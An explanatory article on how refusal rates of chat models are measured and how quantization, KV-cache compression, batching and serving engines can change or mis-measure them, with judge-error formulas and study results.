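# Refusal rates as a safety measure when a language model is quantized or served differently

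## What is a refusal rate, and what changes when a model is served differently?

A chat model is a large language model trained to answer requests and to decline some of them, such as a request for help making a weapon. Its refusal rate is the share of a fixed set of harmful requests that it declines. Developers report this rate as a measure of safety, and people who later alter the model measure the rate again to check that they haven't made the model less safe.

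In a typical case, a developer tests a new chat model and finds that it refuses 95% of the harmful requests in the test. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, each take up 16 bits of memory. A third party rounds them to 4 bits so that the model fits on a laptop, then uploads the copy. Someone runs the same requests through the copy, again finds a refusal rate of about 95%, and concludes that the copy is as safe as the original.

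People who run a model at home normally use a copy like this. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, notes that the chat models on laptops and phones are usually 4-bit copies, about a quarter of the size of the model that the developer evaluated. Making one takes a single command. In llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, the command names an input file, an output file and a rounding scheme, as Kurt (2026) shows in *Which Quantization Should I Use?* Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, held more than 1.5 million models in March 2025, and according to Jørgensen (2025), in *Resource-Efficient Language Models*, a large part of them were rounded versions.

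The *original* is the model as its developer first evaluated it. A *build* is any runnable version of the model, defined by its weights, their number format, and the software that runs it. *Quantization* means storing or computing a model's numbers with fewer bits.

### How a model writes a reply

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. *Decomposing Runtime, Kernel, and Quantization Speedups via a Matched FP16 Intermediate* (Han and Qu, 2026) divides this work into a "prefill" phase, which processes the whole prompt in one or a few passes, and a "decode" phase, which adds the reply token by token.

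The two common ways to pick each token are greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable one, and sampling, which draws at random according to the probabilities. In sampling, a setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens come up. Safety tests mostly use greedy decoding because it should give the same reply every time, while chat products mostly sample. This choice affects the refusal rate even when the model is unchanged. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), the open model Qwen2.5-7B refused 91.0% of the harmful prompts in one test set under greedy decoding and 88.6% under sampling. For the newer Qwen3.5-9B, the figures were 97.0% and 95.9%.

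### Refusals and how evaluators count them

Models learn to refuse after their main training, when developers fine-tune them on human feedback and on examples of harmful requests. A refusal may be a one-line apology or several paragraphs of advice on a safer topic. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) sorts replies into three groups. Full compliance is any direct attempt to answer. In a full refusal, the model states that it will not answer or only suggests an alternative. Partial refusal mixes the two, as when a model objects that killing time at an airport is unsafe and then lists ways to do it. The rubric in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) also counts a reply as a refusal if it looks helpful but withholds the core of what the user asked for.

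On a commercial service, software other than the model can also refuse a request. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between a classifier that stops the request before or during the reply, a refusal written by the model, and a filter that checks the finished text. On one set of harmless requests that models tend to refuse, the provider's classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Anthropic's Opus 5, and the model wrote a refusal to a further 6.2%. Someone who downloads an open model gets only the model, so written refusals are usually the only kind to count for a 4-bit copy on a laptop.

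The calculation itself is an average. An evaluator takes $N$ harmful prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$, collects the build's reply $f(x_i)$ to each, and gives every prompt and reply to a judge $j$, which returns 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise:

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} j\big(x_i, f(x_i)\big)$$

The judge that decides whether a reply is a refusal can be a list of phrases such as "I can't help with", a classifier, another language model or a person, and each makes different kinds of error. Many papers instead report how often the model complies. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) defines an attack success rate as the share of test prompts that elicit the harmful behaviour, under greedy decoding and with a fixed reply length.

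Studies in this area often use three prompt sets. AdvBench, from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), is a list of about 500 harmful requests phrased as instructions. HarmBench contains 510 harmful behaviours, 110 of them involving images, in seven categories that range from cybercrime to copyright violation. XSTest combines 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, with 200 unsafe prompts that resemble them, so it also measures *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests.

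These prompt sets are small. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) used a 520-prompt version of AdvBench in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, so a 95% refusal rate means 494 refusals and 26 answers.

### Rounding the weights

The main reason to round weights is to save memory. By Jørgensen's estimate, a model with 70 billion weights needs about 280 GB at 32 bits per weight, 140 GB at 16 bits and 35 GB at 4 bits. The other reason is speed. During decoding, the hardware reads all the weights from memory at every step, which takes longer than the arithmetic, so storing them in fewer bits gives faster replies.

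The simplest 4-bit scheme in llama.cpp rounds the weights in blocks of 32 and stores one number, the scale, for each block. The program replaces each weight with one of 16 whole numbers, from −8 to 7, and multiplies that number by the scale whenever it uses the weight. If a block's scale is 0.07, the only available values are −0.56, −0.49, −0.42 and so on up to 0.49. A weight of 0.10 is 1.43 times the scale, which rounds to 1, so the weight becomes 0.07. A weight of 0.12 becomes 0.14, and a weight of 0.03 becomes zero. No weight inside the range moves by more than 0.035. With 8 bits there are 256 levels across the same range, and the largest error drops to about 0.002.

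The largest weight in a block determines the scale, so a single outlier makes the rounding coarser for its 31 neighbours. In smaller blocks, an outlier affects fewer weights, but each block needs its own scale, which takes up space. Kaya's standard 4-bit builds store a scale and an offset for every 64 weights, which brings them to 4.5 bits per weight.

Several formats and methods build on this scheme:

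- GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp. It holds many rounding schemes, with names like Q8_0 and Q4_K_M. The schemes with a K group weights into blocks of 256, divide these into smaller groups, and often round the scales as well.
- GPTQ is a method for choosing the rounded values. It uses a short calibration run and an estimate of how each weight affects its layer's output, so that the errors do as little damage there as possible. Frantar, Ashkboos and Hoefler (2022), in *GPTQ*, reduced models with 175 billion weights to 3 or 4 bits in about four hours of GPU time, which let them run such a model on one GPU.
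- AWQ starts from the observation that a small fraction of weights matters far more than the rest. *AWQ* (2023) identifies them by looking at the activations, the intermediate values that the model computes as it reads text, and scales them up before rounding so that they lose less.
- FP8 is a family of 8-bit floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation: a few bits hold the digits and the others hold the exponent. The documentation page vLLM's *Quantized KV Cache* lists two layouts, E4M3, which is more precise, and E5M2, which spends a bit of that precision on a wider range.
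- NVFP4 is the chip maker NVIDIA's 4-bit floating-point format. As *ScaleSweep* (2026) sets out, each number is 0 or plus or minus 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, every 16 numbers share an FP8 scale, and a second scale covers the whole array. The older MXFP4 uses blocks of 32. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) explains the smaller block as a way to fit the values better into such a narrow range. Recent NVIDIA chips multiply these numbers directly, which saves time as well as memory.

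The label "4-bit" therefore indicates a file's size but little about which weights quantization changed, or in which direction. GPTQ and AWQ can produce files with the same format and the same number of bits per weight but different errors in the weights.

Developers of these methods usually check them with capability tests and perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts ordinary text. Xu and colleagues object that because "refusal is a behavior, not a likelihood", neither tests safety.

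### Compressing the cache

A server can also leave the weights alone and round the numbers in the key-value cache. For every token in a conversation, each layer of the model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which it uses when processing later tokens. The software stores them in the cache so that it does not have to compute them again at every step. The cache grows with the length of the conversation and the number of users. In conversations of 128,000 tokens or more, it often takes up most of the GPU's memory, according to *The State of FP8 KV-Cache and Attention Quantization in vLLM* by Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues.

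Storing the cache in FP8 halves its size, so the same hardware can serve more people or longer conversations. According to the figures in SGLang's *Quantized KV Cache*, a 4-bit cache holds about 3.56 times as many tokens as a 16-bit one. The increase is less than fourfold because the scales also take up memory. In vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, an operator can turn on the FP8 cache with one option at start-up, so a model can run as a different build even when its file is identical to the original. Some authors record all these choices in a code such as W4A8KV4, which means 4-bit weights, 8-bit activations and a 4-bit cache.

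### Batching, kernels and engines

Servers usually handle several requests at once. The hardware must read all the weights for each step, so it is much more efficient to read them once and advance many replies together. In continuous batching, the server adds a new request to the batch as soon as another finishes.

The other requests in a batch can affect a model's reply to a prompt, although mathematically they should not. This happens because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example: adding 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> yields 0, while subtracting first yields 0.1. GPU software splits long sums differently for small and large batches, and batch size depends on how busy the server is. The same prompt can therefore get different replies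 at different times of day, even under greedy decoding. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, argues that this is why evaluators should treat batching as a variable to test.

Kernels are the small programs that do this arithmetic. Each carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, and the same operation may have several kernels, each fast on different hardware. An engine, such as vLLM, SGLang or llama.cpp, schedules requests, manages memory and calls the kernels. Operators change engines and kernels for speed, often at the same time as they quantize the model. Han and Qu measured the parts of such a combined change separately for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. The new engine alone made the model 1.90 times as fast, and the 4-bit weights with their special kernel made it a further 1.36 times as fast,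 for a total of 2.58 times. An evaluator who compares only the original and final set-ups cannot tell whether a change in refusals came from the rounding or from the engine.

Most differences between kernels are tiny, but some are large. Kübler and colleagues found that an FP8 kernel on one generation of NVIDIA chips lost precision in very long sums. The score on a test of finding one fact in a 128,000-token text fell from 91% to 13%. Correcting the kernel brought it back to 89%.

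### Same replies, same decisions or same rate

Someone who reports that a changed build refuses as before may mean that it gives the same replies, refuses the same requests, or has the same overall refusal rate.

A changed build gives the *same replies* as the original if it produces the same text, token for token. Under greedy decoding, you can check this by comparing the two builds' output files. When replies are sampled, the same build can answer the same prompt differently each time, so *same replies* means instead that both builds are equally likely to give any particular reply.

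The changed build makes the *same decisions* as the original if it refuses exactly the same requests, even if the wording differs. A *lost refusal* is a request that the original refused and the changed build answers, and a *gained refusal* is the reverse. *Churn* is the share of requests that are lost or gained refusals, so it is zero when the two builds make the same decisions.

Two builds have the *same rate* if they refuse the same number of prompts, even if the prompts differ. The difference between their rates, the *shift*, is the number of gained refusals minus the number of lost ones, divided by the number of prompts. If each build answers 26 of the 520 AdvBench prompts, the shift is zero whether they answer the same 26 or two entirely different sets of 26. In the second case, the churn is 10%.

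If two builds of a model give identical replies, they make the same decisions and have the same refusal rate, but the text can change without changing the decisions, and individual decisions can change without changing the rate. Kaya tested 8-bit builds of three small models, with 3 to 4 billion weights each, on 562 harmful requests. Each reply was forced to begin with the first eight tokens of a compliant one, which leaves many replies close to the line between complying and refusing. Rerunning the original weights of two of the models on 100 of these prompts reproduced every reply exactly. The 8-bit builds matched the original's text on only 8%, 35% and 7% of prompts. The judge's label changed on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of prompts, but the rate of harmful replies moved by only +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 percentage points, none of them distinguishable from zero. Fewer labels would probably change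 on ordinary requests, where a model is further from that line.

Comparing the text is enough to check whether two setups give the same replies. Checking whether they make the same refusal decisions, or refuse at the same rate, also requires a judge to label each reply, and any error in those labels carries over into the comparison.

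## What counts as a refusal, and can the counting hide or invent a change?

Suppose a user asks a chat model to write a phishing email, and the model replies with a paragraph on how to recognise one, without an apology or "I can't". A judge that searches for refusal phrases counts the reply as an answer, while a judge that looks for harmful content finds none and counts it as a refusal. If a 4-bit copy of the model replies this way to requests that the original refused outright, safety will appear to fall under the first judge and stay the same under the second.

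### Five ways to label a reply

The simplest way to detect refusals is to search each reply, ignoring capitalization, for any phrase on a list. Some programs search only near the start of the reply. HarmBench's list has 31 entries, such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI". For *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), two annotators labelled 200 replies from 32 models, and this list found only 53 of the 94 refusals. Most of the 41 it missed declined in indirect language. Of the replies the list flagged, 93.0% were refusals.

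Phrase lists also go out of date. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted apologies in refusals by OpenAI and Anthropic models. Models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, and by early 2026 the figure was between 0 and 4%. Across 16 recent models, though, 90% of refusals still contained a phrase that directly turned the request down, and in the remaining 10% the reader had to infer the refusal.

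A refusal classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to decide whether a reply declines the request. WildGuard, a common one with 7 billion weights, labels refusal and harmful content separately. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), WildGuard agreed with the consensus of three human annotators on 96.3% of replies to the XSTest prompts, and phrase matching agreed on 90.0%. WildGuard's disagreements were over ambiguous, partly compliant replies. In the 32-model sample, HarmBench's phrase list agreed with the annotators on only 77.5%, so a list that works well on one set of replies may not work on another.

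A harm classifier, such as Meta's Llama Guard or the one that comes with HarmBench, checks whether a reply contains harmful content or carries out the harmful request, not whether the model refused. When evaluators turn its output into a refusal rate, they count every reply that isn't harmful as a refusal, including nonsense and answers to some other question. Harm classifiers also measure over-refusal poorly. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compared Llama Guard 3 with phrase matching on harmless prompts, and Llama Guard 3 usually found less over-refusal in fine-tuned versions of the open model Gemma.

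A general language model can also act as the judge. It reads the request, the reply and a written rubric, and returns a label. This is the most flexible method, but its results depend on the rubric and on which model does the judging. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of biology prompts, shows how badly one judge can fail. It counted "non-responsive" replies as refusals in its main run. In a later check, one of three judges gave that label to 58.1% of replies, while the other two gave it to 17.3% and 10.5% of the same replies. Many of the disputed replies were long technical answers. Language-model judges also sometimes refuse to classify a reply, and Li and colleagues lost 0.5% of their replies for this reason.

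Some evaluators combine methods. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) runs a small classifier on every reply, then uses a language model to check only the replies that the classifier did not label as refusals. This saves computing time, but the language model can only add refusals to the count. If the classifier mistakes an answer with a cautious opening for a refusal, no later step corrects the error.

Human labels are the usual reference for all of these, although people disagree too. Researchers often report agreement between two annotators as Cohen's kappa (κ), which is 0 when they agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. The two annotators in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* reached 0.81, and a language model fine-tuned for SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests, reached 0.80 against their consensus.

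### Borderline replies

These methods mostly agree on a one-line apology and on a full set of instructions. They come apart on the replies in between:

| Judge | Partial compliance | Polite non-assistance without a refusal phrase | Incoherent text | Reply that stops at the length limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | Refusal if a listed phrase appears, otherwise an answer | Answer | Answer, unless a listed phrase appears | Depends on whether a phrase came before the cut |
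| Refusal classifier | Varies, and the most common source of disputes | Usually a refusal | Depends on its training examples | Judges only the text it has |
| Harm classifier | Harmful if the harmful part is there | Not harmful | Not harmful | Not harmful if the cut came before the harmful part |
| Language-model judge | Depends on the rubric | Refusal, if the rubric covers it | Some rubrics have a separate label | Depends on the rubric |
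| Person | Depends on the instructions | Refusal | Some instructions have a separate label | May infer where the reply was heading |

Partial compliance causes the most trouble because researchers count it in opposite ways. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users react to refusals, defines it as general information that no one could act on, given without any refusal phrase, and counts it as a kind of refusal. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, counts a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's refusals) as successful even if it only partly works. Kaya counts a partial answer to a harmful request as harmful, and a partial refusal of a harmless request as a refusal. Both rules count the partial response against the model, which is reasonable for a safety test.

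The rule for counting refusals can affect the refusal rate as much as quantization does. On 200 harmful prompts, the 16 models in Li and colleagues' study complied fully in 17% of cases, complied partly in 4%, and declined in 77%. A provider's filter blocked the remaining 2%. The refusal rate is 77% if only complete, written refusals count, 81% if partial answers also count, and 83% if blocked requests count as well. Li and colleagues based these labels on what each reply provided, because a reply may include a refusal and then answer the request anyway.

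Incoherent replies and requests for clarification also need a counting rule. Kaya's judge has a separate label for incoherent replies, which do not count as harmful. The judge in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) labels a reply "ambiguous" if it only asks for missing information. These replies stay in the total but count as neither compliance nor refusal. Separate labels are particularly useful for heavily compressed builds, which may stop refusing because they can no longer write sensible text.

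Judges of harm also do worse once the obvious refusals are gone. Mu tested six of them on two sets of human-labelled replies, using the same underlying language model wherever a method needed one. On a mixed set of 400 replies, the best method, which splits each request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each, agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time. JailbreakBench's judge, which gives a single overall verdict, did worst on the main combined measure of error. On a second set of 330 replies without any explicit refusals, more than a third of the replies this judge called successful jailbreaks were ones that humans had labelled as failures. Replies like these are probably also the most likely to get a different label when a build changes.

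### How a judge's errors affect a comparison

An imperfect judge need not ruin a comparison between two builds, provided that it makes the same errors on both. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, set out when it does. Let $\pi$ be a build's true refusal rate. The judge's sensitivity $s$, also called recall, is the share of real refusals that it labels as refusals. Its specificity $c$ is the share of all other replies that it correctly labels as something else. The measured rate $m$ is then

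$$m = s\,\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi)$$

The first term is the refusals that the judge finds, and the second is the answers that it mistakes for refusals.

Suppose a judge has perfect specificity, meaning it never counts a non-refusal as a refusal. The original model and the changed build both refuse 90% of requests, but the changed build words its refusals differently, and the judge's sensitivity falls from 0.95 to 0.80. The measured refusal rate drops by 13.5 points, from 85.5% to 72%, even though the true rate is the same.

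The counting can also hide a real change. Suppose the true refusal rate falls from 90% to 85%, but the changed build uses more of the phrases the judge recognises, so the judge's sensitivity rises from 0.85 to 0.90. The measured rate is then 76.5% for both builds, and the five-point drop doesn't show.

Abbas and colleagues split the measured difference between an original $f$ and a quantized build $q$ into three parts. If $\Delta$ stands for the quantized build's value minus the original's, then

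$$\Delta m = (s_f + c_f - 1)\,\Delta\pi + \pi_q\,\Delta s - (1-\pi_q)\,\Delta c$$

If the judge's error rates are the same for both builds, only the first part remains. For any judge better than chance, this part has the same sign as the true change but is smaller. The keyword list in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* has a sensitivity of 56.4% and a specificity of 96.2%. With those rates for both builds, a true fall of 10 points would appear as a fall of about 5.3 points. The other two parts appear only when the error rates differ between the builds, and they can create a false change or reverse the direction of a real one.

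Which judge errors matter most depends on how often the model refuses. Under the formula, if a build refuses 95% of harmful requests, a 10-point loss of sensitivity lowers the measured rate by 9.5 points, while a 10-point loss of specificity raises it by only 0.5. The main danger for a model that refuses nearly everything on the list is therefore a judge that misses some of its ways of refusing, while for a very small model that refuses little, it is a judge that mistakes answers for refusals.

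Someone who knows the judge's error rates can work backwards to the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction from epidemiology, where researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{m + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

The error rates come from a sample of replies with human labels, and each build needs its own sample. If the original's error rates were used for the changed build, the measured 72% in the first example above would be corrected to 75.8%, because the calculation would use a sensitivity of 0.95 when the real one is 0.80. The invented fall would grow from 13.5 to 14.2 percentage points. In the second example, the corrected rate would be 90% for both builds, hiding the real loss.

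*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports this problem in real data, though the judges were grading exam answers rather than refusals, and the comparison was between two different models. For one judge, $s + c - 1$ on biology questions was 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for the other's. In the case study, a correction using shared error rates gave a confident but wrong result about which model was better. A judge's error rates should usually differ less between two builds of the same model than between two unrelated models, but the only way to find out is to label replies from both builds.

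### How much of a measured fall is real?

Abbas and colleagues applied this reasoning to eight chat models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion weights. They ran each model on the 520 AdvBench requests in 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit (NF4) form, and stopped each reply at 64 tokens. Their first judge was a typical keyword check, which counted a reply as a refusal if it was empty or if its first 200 characters contained any of 30 phrases.

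Two annotators then labelled 100 replies, 90 of them to AdvBench requests. By their labels, the keyword list had found only 33.3% of the refusals in the AdvBench replies, for two main reasons. One family of models wrote "can't" with a curly apostrophe, while the list had a straight one, so the phrases never matched. Other refusals came after a preamble of more than 200 characters, and the program didn't search that far.

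The 33.3% figure understates how well the list worked in normal use, because the researchers had already noticed both problems and deliberately added 20 replies affected by them to the sample. Among the other replies, the list found 60.0% of refusals. Across all the AdvBench replies, it flagged 91% as many refusals as a corrected version that converts the apostrophes and searches the whole text. The corrected version can still miss refusals worded differently from its 30 phrases. For example, Li and colleagues quote a refusal by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that opens with "I'm not going to help with this", a sentence that contains none of them.

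On the annotated sample, the corrected list found 80.0% of refusals, and 80.0% of the replies it flagged were refusals. WildGuard found 95.2% of refusals, and 83.3% of the replies it flagged were refusals. The smallest version of Llama Guard 3, which classifies harm, found 57.1% of the replies that gave full or partial harmful help, and fewer than half of the replies it flagged gave such help.

The human labels are themselves not very reliable. Before discussing their disagreements, the two annotators reached a κ of 0.38 on four categories and 0.43 on whether a reply was a refusal. Both are far below the 0.81 in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*. The sample was harder, since it favoured replies on which the automatic judges disagreed, and models this small often write replies that are hard to classify.

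To estimate the true effect of 4-bit rounding, Abbas and colleagues sorted all 12,480 AdvBench replies into four groups, according to whether the corrected list found a refusal and whether Llama Guard found harm. The human labels gave the share of real refusals and of harmful answers in each group. They then weighted these shares by the size of each group in the original models and in the 4-bit builds. Averaged over the eight models, the results were:

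| Measure | Original | 4-bit build | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, corrected keyword list | 58.0% | 53.3% | −4.7 |
| Refusals, WildGuard | 59.2% | 55.0% | −4.2 |
| "Safe" replies, Llama Guard | 65.2% | 61.7% | −3.5 |
| Refusals, estimated from human labels | 63.6% | 60.0% | −3.6 |
| Harmful compliance, estimated from human labels | 28.0% | 30.6% | +2.6 |

The 4-bit builds refused less by every measure. The size of the fall varied between measures, and the refusal rate itself varied even more. Someone who measured the originals with Llama Guard and the 4-bit builds with the keyword list would report a fall of almost 12 points.

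The refusal rate measured by the keyword list fell by 4.7 points. About 2.6 of those points came from replies that now complied harmfully, 1.0 from replies that neither refused nor did any harm, and 1.1 from replies that human labellers still marked as refusals but the list no longer matched. Treating the whole fall as new harmful answers would therefore overstate their increase by about 80%.

The 95% interval for the rise in harmful compliance runs from 1.7 to 3.5 points, which is surprisingly narrow for an estimate based on 90 labelled replies. It depends on assuming that, within each of the four groups, humans would label the same share of replies harmful at 4 bits as at 16 bits. If that share were 2.6 points lower in every group at 4 bits, there would be no rise, and if it were 2.6 points higher, the rise would double. Both are possible, since the difference estimated from the labelled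 replies is 4.9 points, with an interval from −23.1 to +31.0. The study was meant to test whether a judge's errors change with quantization, but its best estimate depends on assuming that they do not change within each group. The direction of the effect has much better support than its size, because it was the same under WildGuard and the corrected list in all eight models.

### When the wording changes but the decision does not

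*When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gap between judges when the key-value cache was compressed by eviction, which deletes entries instead of rounding them. Each prompt contained safety instructions, then 2,048 tokens of neutral filler, then a harmful request. After the model had read the prompt, the software kept only the first four tokens and the last 30% of the cache.

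By a keyword list's count, Qwen2.5-3B refused 98.0% of 200 requests with the full cache and 80.5% after eviction. Two other measures of the same replies barely changed. The rate went from 99.0% to 99.5% with HarmBench's harm classifier, and from 95.0% to 95.5% with a language model judge using a similar rubric. Qwen2.5-3B scored 50% on a set of mathematics questions both times, so a general loss of ability does not explain the fall in keyword refusals.

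A human annotator labelled 56 replies on which the keyword list and the classifier disagreed, and sided with the classifier on 53. In 51 cases, the reply was a refusal that the list had missed, usually because the model withheld help without using a standard phrase. A second annotator agreed with the first on 28 of 30 replies. If the classifier's rates are right and the list never mistakes an answer for a refusal, the list's sensitivity fell from about 0.99 to 0.81 while the true refusal rate hardly moved, which closely matches the first worked example above.

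The gap depended on the conditions:

| Setting | Fall in keyword refusals (points) | Fall in classifier refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, 2,048 tokens of filler | 17.5 | −0.5 |
| Same, 512 tokens of filler | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Same, no filler | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Same, without the safety instructions | 20.0 | 2.0 |
| Same, with SnapKV instead of simple eviction | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit weights | 1.5 | 0.5 |
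| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit weights | 57.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, official HarmBench prompts | 4.5 | 4.5 |

SnapKV also discards most of the cache, but it chooses which entries to keep by how much attention the model pays to them. The gap disappeared with this method, and also without any filler. It remained when Chen and colleagues removed the safety instructions, so losing those instructions cannot be the main cause. They suspect that long prompts put pressure on the early tokens, which influence how the model words a refusal.

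A fall in keyword refusals can reflect a real change in the model's behavior. On the official HarmBench prompts, the keyword list and the classifier both showed a fall of 4.5 points, from 91.0% to 86.5% for the list and from 97.0% to 92.5% for the classifier, so some of the model's refusals had probably turned into harmful answers.

The result for Llama-3.2-3B is uncertain. The keyword rate fell from 96.0% to 39.0% while the classifier rate stayed at 100%, so the two methods classified at least 122 of the 200 replies after eviction differently. That is more than twice as many replies as the annotator checked in the whole study. A harm classifier scores refusals and harmless nonsense the same way, so without human labels we can't tell how many of the 122 replies were refusals.

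### When replies stop too early

Human and automatic labels can also differ because a reply is incomplete. Kaya compared the original Qwen2.5-3B with a 4-bit build, using the same forced openings as in the 8-bit test. The 4-bit build gave more harmful replies by every measure, but the increase was 6.2 percentage points according to the language-model judge, 11.0 according to Llama Guard and 19.4 according to the human labels.

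Kaya traces much of the difference to the limit of 128 tokens per reply, which 85% of the 4-bit build's replies reached. Many of these opened with cautious remarks and were cut off around when they began to comply. The language-model judge tended to label a reply as harmful only if harmful content had already appeared. Kaya, who did all the human labelling, counted a reply as harmful once it had clearly begun to deliver. The two disagreed on 27.9% of the replies that hit the limit and 12.9% of those that ended before it.

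The human figure has a wide 95% interval, from 6.0 to 33.4 points, because of sampling. Kaya labelled all 101 pairs of replies in which the judge had given the two builds different labels, but only 25 of the 393 pairs in which the judge had found neither reply harmful. Each of those 25 pairs represents about 16 prompts, so a handful of them can move the estimate by several points. Kaya was also the only annotator, so it is unknown whether another person would have chosen the same labels.

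Longer replies partly test this explanation. If the unfinished replies would have gone on to give harmful help, the increase measured by the judge should be larger when the replies are longer. On 150 of the prompts, that increase rose from 4.0 points at 128 tokens to 6.0 at 384, which is the expected direction but still far below 19.4. Either many of the replies never gave the help they had begun to offer, or the judge also missed harm for other reasons, and 150 prompts are too few to tell which.

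A short token limit distorts the refusal count less when the model is free to open with a refusal. Abbas and colleagues repeated part of their test on two models with a limit of 256 tokens instead of 64. At most three keyword labels changed for any model and number format, all to refusals.

### Which definition suits which purpose?

An evaluator who wants to know whether a changed build gives more harmful help needs a harm judge and replies long enough for the harm to appear. It is clearer to report the result as a rate of harmful replies than to call everything else a refusal. A refusal classifier or a language-model judge, with separate labels for partial answers and incoherent text, is better for checking whether the build still declines the same requests. These tools are also better for measuring over-refusal, because replies to harmless requests are rarely harmful whether the model answers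 or declines.

A keyword list is good enough for spotting sudden changes in the refusal rate while the build stays the same, since its errors should then stay roughly constant. It is less reliable for comparing two builds, so a fall in keyword refusals is best treated as a reason to read the replies. Having people label every reply is too expensive, so they should start with replies on which two judges disagree and prompts whose label differs between the builds. Abbas and colleagues recommend labelling the replies to those differing prompts in both number formats, which would directly test the assumption behind their estimate. The annotators should not know which build produced which reply.

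## How can a rounding difference turn a refusal into an answer?

Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, refused to explain how to pick a lock when a server processed the question alone, but explained it when the same question was in a batch of eight. Chimeraforge's *Conclusive Report 138-143*, from the project behind Kadadekar's papers, attributes the change to a tiny numerical difference in the scores for the first token. The two replies do start with different words, "I" in the refusal and "Lock" in the answer.

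### From a sum to a token

Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. Thinking Machines added eight numbers whose exact sum is zero in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

Replies vary because the size of the batch changes the order in which a GPU adds numbers. In a large batch, each core can work through a whole sum by itself. In a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each sum between several cores and combines the parts. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests therefore gives the same replies. A common explanation is that a GPU's cores finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines found that this isn't the cause in language models, because the same matrix multiplication gave exactly the same result 1,000 times in a row.

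Quantization instead affects the scores by changing the weights, and the resulting errors build up from layer to layer. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 146* (2026) found that in a 4-bit GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, the average error in most of the activations grew from 0.031 at layer 3 to 0.144 at layer 13.

Either kind of difference slightly changes every token's final score. Under greedy decoding, the output changes only if a different token then scores highest. If "I" scores 14.3 and "Lock" scores 14.1, lowering the first by 0.15 and raising the second by 0.15 reverses their order. If "Lock" started at 9, "I" would still score highest after the same changes.

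Near-ties are fairly common. The usual 16-bit format rounds scores of this size coarsely, so two tokens can have exactly the same score. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) found an exact tie for first place at a median of 1.16% of greedy decoding steps, or about two in a 200-token reply. The rate ranged from 0.15% to 6.21% depending on the model and the text.

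### From a token to a reply

A model reads its own earlier tokens, so one changed token alters the input to every later step. Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times under greedy decoding. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". In total there were 80 different replies, and the most common appeared 78 times. The effect can be larger in reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, small rounding differences in early tokens led to different chains of thought and sometimes affected accuracy.

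Most changes caused by rounding are harmless, as with the two versions of Feynman's birthplace, which are both true. A change matters for safety when one of the two most likely next tokens begins a refusal and the other begins an answer, because the model tends to continue the way it started.

When a product samples its replies, it draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities rather than always taking the most likely one. A rounding difference shifts those probabilities, which makes a refusal slightly more or less likely each time someone sends the prompt.

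### The decision-margin model

The *decision margin*, $m$, is how far the leading option is ahead of the runner-up before anything changes. The simplest model of what happens next adds a random disturbance $\varepsilon$ to it, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The decision flips if the disturbance is large enough to reverse the sign of the margin, which has probability

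$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. This probability falls quickly as the margin grows:

| Margin | 0 | 0.5σ | 1σ | 2σ | 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a flip | 50% | 31% | 16% | 2.3% | 0.13% |

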